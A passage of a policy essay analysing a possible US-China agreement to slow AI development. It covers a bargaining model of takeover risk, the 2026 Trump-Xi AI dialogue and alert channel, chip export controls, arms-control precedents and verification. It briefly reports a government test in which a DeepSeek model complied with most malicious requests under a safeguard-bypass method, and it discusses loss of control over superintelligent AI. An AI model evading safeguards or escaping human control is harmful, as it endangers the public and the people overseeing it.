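| Leaders believe in the danger | The pace of change frightens people, though Beijing never accepts that its own AI is misaligned | AI dominates the 2028 US election, and the danger is much clearer by 2029 |
| The side ahead has a reason to stop | America gets the larger share, and only Washington knows the secret terms | Winning the race is worth little if nobody can control the winning AI |
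| The side behind has a reason not to wait | China expects to fall steadily further behind | China's share of world compute rises from 8% to 20%, and it can read everyone's research |
| Both accept inspection | Superintelligent AIs persuade both governments that the checks will work | Each country's auditors work in the other's data centres and chip factories |

A simple calculation shows how the first three conditions depend on each other. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, and values both losing it and an AI takeover at 0. It should then prefer a deal that gives it a share *s* of the benefits if

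*s* > *p* × *R* / *D*,

where *p* is its chance of winning the race, *R* is the chance that a race avoids a takeover, and *D* is the chance that a deal avoids one. Lifland's estimates put *R* at 25% and *D* at 72%. The table assumes that Washington is 90% sure of winning.

| What both governments believe about the danger | Share the US needs | Share China needs if it expects a 10% chance of winning | Share China needs if it expects a 50% chance |
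|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's figures | 31% | 3% | 17% |
| Moderate (*R* = 80%, *D* = 90%) | 80% | 9% | 44% |
| None | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The two shares can't add up to more than 100%. If both governments accept Lifland's figures, there is plenty of room for a deal even when China greatly overestimates its chances. If both see moderate danger, a deal is possible only if China agrees that it is losing. If neither sees any danger, they have nothing to gain by signing.

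The calculation suggests that American beliefs matter most, because the United States is ahead and would give up more by stopping. It leaves out pride, trade and the next election, which real governments also care about.

### The September refusal and the September dialogue

Around 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the AI industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

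On 14 September he went further, writing on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in The New Daily's *Trump*, 2026). He added that the government already has tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

By 21 September, Trump's officials had already discussed AI with their Chinese counterparts during trade consultations. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted these talks with Trump's public statements. Xi visited Washington that week, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents.

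China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text uses "AI". Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence", so his administration uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The dialogue therefore isn't specifically about superintelligence in the sense that matters to Plan A. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, which the State Council didn't use. This disagreement is trivial, but a treaty would require both governments to define much harder terms, such as "capabilities research".

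On 28 September, China publicly welcomed the dialogue with the US, calling it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi had told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

This is weak evidence that Chinese leaders believe AI is dangerous. Beijing would probably welcome talks even if they did not, because a country that is behind gains from slowing the one ahead.

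### What Shenzhen added

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a 10 November speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. A week after the speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

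On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The same day, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay about the danger of an "intelligence explosion". It warned that AI might develop aims people never intended, and that humanity might not survive.

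Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs (2026) reports his view in *Trump on superintelligence*, but cautions that the essay doesn't call for slowing down and that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

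Even so, the essay is better evidence than Xi's diplomatic remarks, because the journal is meant mainly for the Party rather than for American negotiators. Chinese companies seem less worried. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence.

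Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the security risks of AI and always keep it under human control (Xiong 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

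The next day Trump sounded different, telling reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" and saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither agreement. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, found little of substance in Trump's announcements.

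Trump went from rejecting guardrails to promising joint ones in under ten weeks, so his position isn't fixed. But he hasn't said what the guardrails are, and he could change his mind again as quickly.

The military commitment also has a precedent. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers more decisions but, like the 2024 agreement, includes no way to check compliance.

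### How the conditions stand

| Condition | Evidence from September to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leaders believe in the danger | Trump dismissed it in September and softened in November; an authoritative Chinese journal has described it plainly |
| The side ahead has a reason to stop | Trump and Bessent both want to keep the American lead |
| The side behind has a reason not to wait | New chip restrictions make waiting harder, but China is still building its own chip industry |
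| Both accept inspection | Neither has publicly proposed it |

The fourth condition is the furthest from being met. An alert channel relies on each country to report its own incidents, whereas Plan A would put Chinese auditors in American data centres. The channel could still help a later agreement, because officials who already report accidents to each other would find it easier to tell an accident from a breach.

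American voters may be more open to a slowdown than the White House is. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. But supporting safety rules in general is easier than supporting Chinese inspections of American data centres, and opponents of a treaty would talk mainly about the inspections.

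A formal treaty also needs a two-thirds vote of the Senate. A president can avoid the vote by signing an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Neither option suits an agreement that has to last eleven years.

Personal relations between the leaders won't last that long either. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor would probably be the one to sign Plan A. The record of 2026 is therefore better evidence of whether the two governments are preparing for a deal than of whether they would accept one in 2029. They have started to talk but have barely begun to prepare.

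### Would China rather catch up?

China might prefer to build its own chips and negotiate later as an equal. Bessent's comments after the Shenzhen summit, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), are some evidence for this. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best chip China can legally buy from Nvidia, while they try to develop their own. If Beijing is holding those orders back, it is giving up computing power now for independence later. But the companies may also be ordering few H200s because they can rent or smuggle better chips.

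Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. The figures in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, support him. An analysis it cites expects Huawei to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and only 2% in 2027. If Huawei then doubled its output relative to Nvidia's every year, which would be extraordinarily fast, it would need another

log₂(100 / 2) ≈ 5.6 years

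to draw level, so it would do so around 2033. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding is mid-2028. If he is roughly right, China would catch up in chips several years too late. If AI develops more slowly than he expects, waiting is a sensible strategy.

China's decision therefore depends as much on how it expects AI to develop as on what it fears. A government that expects human-level AI but no rapid takeoff, as jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies do, would see no urgent reason to give up its chip programme or open its factories to American auditors.

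Plan A tries to make the offer attractive anyway by giving China a much larger share of a fast-growing total. The economic argument is strong, but Beijing would have to trust Washington to keep allowing the growth. Washington was tightening its controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a deal was another way to keep them behind.

### Would America rather extend its lead?

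Anthropic's May paper makes the most detailed case for staying ahead. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, the gaps remain open and the two countries are level.

The paper recommends three main policies:

- stopping chip smuggling, Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres, and gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment;
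- stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the outputs;
- promoting exports of American AI, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector under tighter controls, according to one study that the paper cites. The administration has already adopted part of this programme. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to restrict remote access to chips in foreign data centres, but the bill hadn't passed the Senate when Anthropic published its paper. The Commerce Department's November rules now partly overlap with the bill.

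Anthropic also argues that the lead is good for safety. It says that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and that governments avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. It also doubts that Chinese developers are careful enough. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage.

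The bargaining calculation partly supports this argument. Disagreement about who would win makes a deal harder to reach, and a large, obvious lead removes most of that disagreement. China might then accept terms that it would refuse in a close race.

But an American lead makes an agreement like Plan A less attractive to Washington. A president who is 90% sure of winning and sees little danger would demand nearly everything. China would then have to accept a permanent disadvantage, with no guarantee that America wouldn't later use its lead against it.

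Also, even if the US had a large lead over China, a company that slowed down for two years would fall far behind its domestic rivals. To turn the national lead into time for safety work, the government would have to slow all the companies. Anthropic's May paper proposes using the lead to set rules and norms and doesn't propose a slowdown, but Amodei was asking for one by September.

The two positions are compatible. Chip controls make it easier for America to slow down alone, because they give it a larger lead to use up. They would help bring about an agreement only if Washington also said what China could do to get them lifted. So far, Bessent has presented the lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, not as something to trade.

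### Lessons from weapons that were easier to count

Another doubt is that successful arms control dealt with large, distinctive objects such as missiles and warships, whereas AI development depends on software. Four earlier agreements suggest this doubt is partly justified.

| Agreement | What it limited | Main check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Ships too large to hide for long | Navies competed in cruisers instead, and Japan left in 1936 |
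| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Both sides put more warheads on each missile |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Medium-range land-based missiles | Inspectors on site | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 after the US accused Russia of cheating |

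SALT I is the closest parallel to an agreement that only counts chips. American and Soviet negotiators limited launchers because satellites could see them, and the two countries then competed on warheads, which satellites couldn't count. If governments limited chips alone, companies would likewise have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of each chip. Plan A also regulates algorithms, but a small laboratory can look like any other, which is the problem that defeated the biological weapons treaty.

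The INF Treaty is more encouraging. For years, American inspectors were stationed at the gate of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. The factory still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so the inspectors scanned large containers leaving the factory. Auditors at a chip factory would have a similar job. Unlike a missile, though, a chip that leaves the factory for permitted work can be switched to forbidden training within minutes, so auditors would have to keep checking it for as long as it worked.

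Moscow refused inspections of this kind for decades, then accepted them within a few years of Mikhail Gorbachev taking power. Present Chinese and American attitudes to inspectors are therefore a poor guide to what new leaders might accept. Arms control talks can also take years. SALT I took two and a half years, even though verification relied on satellites that both countries already had. The INF talks took six years, including a long break after the Soviet delegation walked out. Governments that wanted a deal in 2029 would probably need to start serious talks in 2027.

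Under the naval treaty, Japan accepted 60% of the American and British limits on battleships, partly because it expected to do worse in an unrestricted building race. Plan A would set almost the same ratio for compute, with China's share reaching about 57% (20/35) of the American share by 2040. Many Japanese officers came to see their limit as a humiliation, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. China may likewise become dissatisfied after a decade of growth, even if its share seems generous when it signs.

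### If AI is an ordinary technology

Some critics think no such agreement is needed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies, hospitals and governments adopt new tools slowly, even very capable ones. They think people can control AI with familiar methods such as auditing, monitoring and good computer security. They also warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure, and they would rather make society resilient to misuse.

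The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, which adopt their own models almost immediately and where the scenarios' most dangerous events happen. Slow adoption elsewhere, such as a hospital taking ten years to buy an AI system, does nothing to slow an AI that is designing its successor. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, mostly with help from AI, supports the project on this point. The finding doesn't show that the acceleration will continue until it produces superintelligence, or that people would lose control if it did.

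Plan A would be harmful if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because its ban on new open-weight models would weaken the resilience they want and its kill switches could wreck the economy by accident. But if they are wrong and governments haven't prepared, the damage could be permanent.

That asymmetry is a good argument for preparing, but a weaker one for signing Plan A now, since a bad agreement also has risks. The two camps could support some of the same early measures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour better reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help verify a treaty.

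### Steps that would keep an agreement possible

The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends two steps, monitoring of AI compute by American intelligence agencies and tighter chip controls, and neither requires Beijing's consent.

Monitoring is useful under almost any strategy. It helps enforce export controls today, and a future president could use it to estimate how many chips China should declare. Closing the gaps in the controls is a harder choice. Better records and fewer smuggled chips would make a later count more accurate, but stricter limits also give Beijing another reason to doubt that Washington wants a fair agreement. A president could reduce that doubt by tightening record-keeping first and leaving the limits on sales open to negotiation.

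The alert channel is the obvious place for the two governments to work together. They could agree on what counts as a serious incident, name the officials who will answer alerts, and run a drill. They could also widen the planned exchange on testing models to include verification equipment, with engineers from both countries trying to defeat the same network tap or power sensor. Neither side would have to slow down or reveal a model, and the tests would produce evidence about whether the devices work.

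RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?*, an opinion piece from July 2025, argues that Trump is well suited to strike a superintelligence deal because he is sceptical of endless wars, worries about nuclear-scale threats and likes to negotiate directly with other leaders. His remark about joint guardrails makes that more plausible than it looked in September. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027. Tariffs will probably take up most of the meeting, but staffing the alert channel and scheduling a first drill would need little of the leaders' time.
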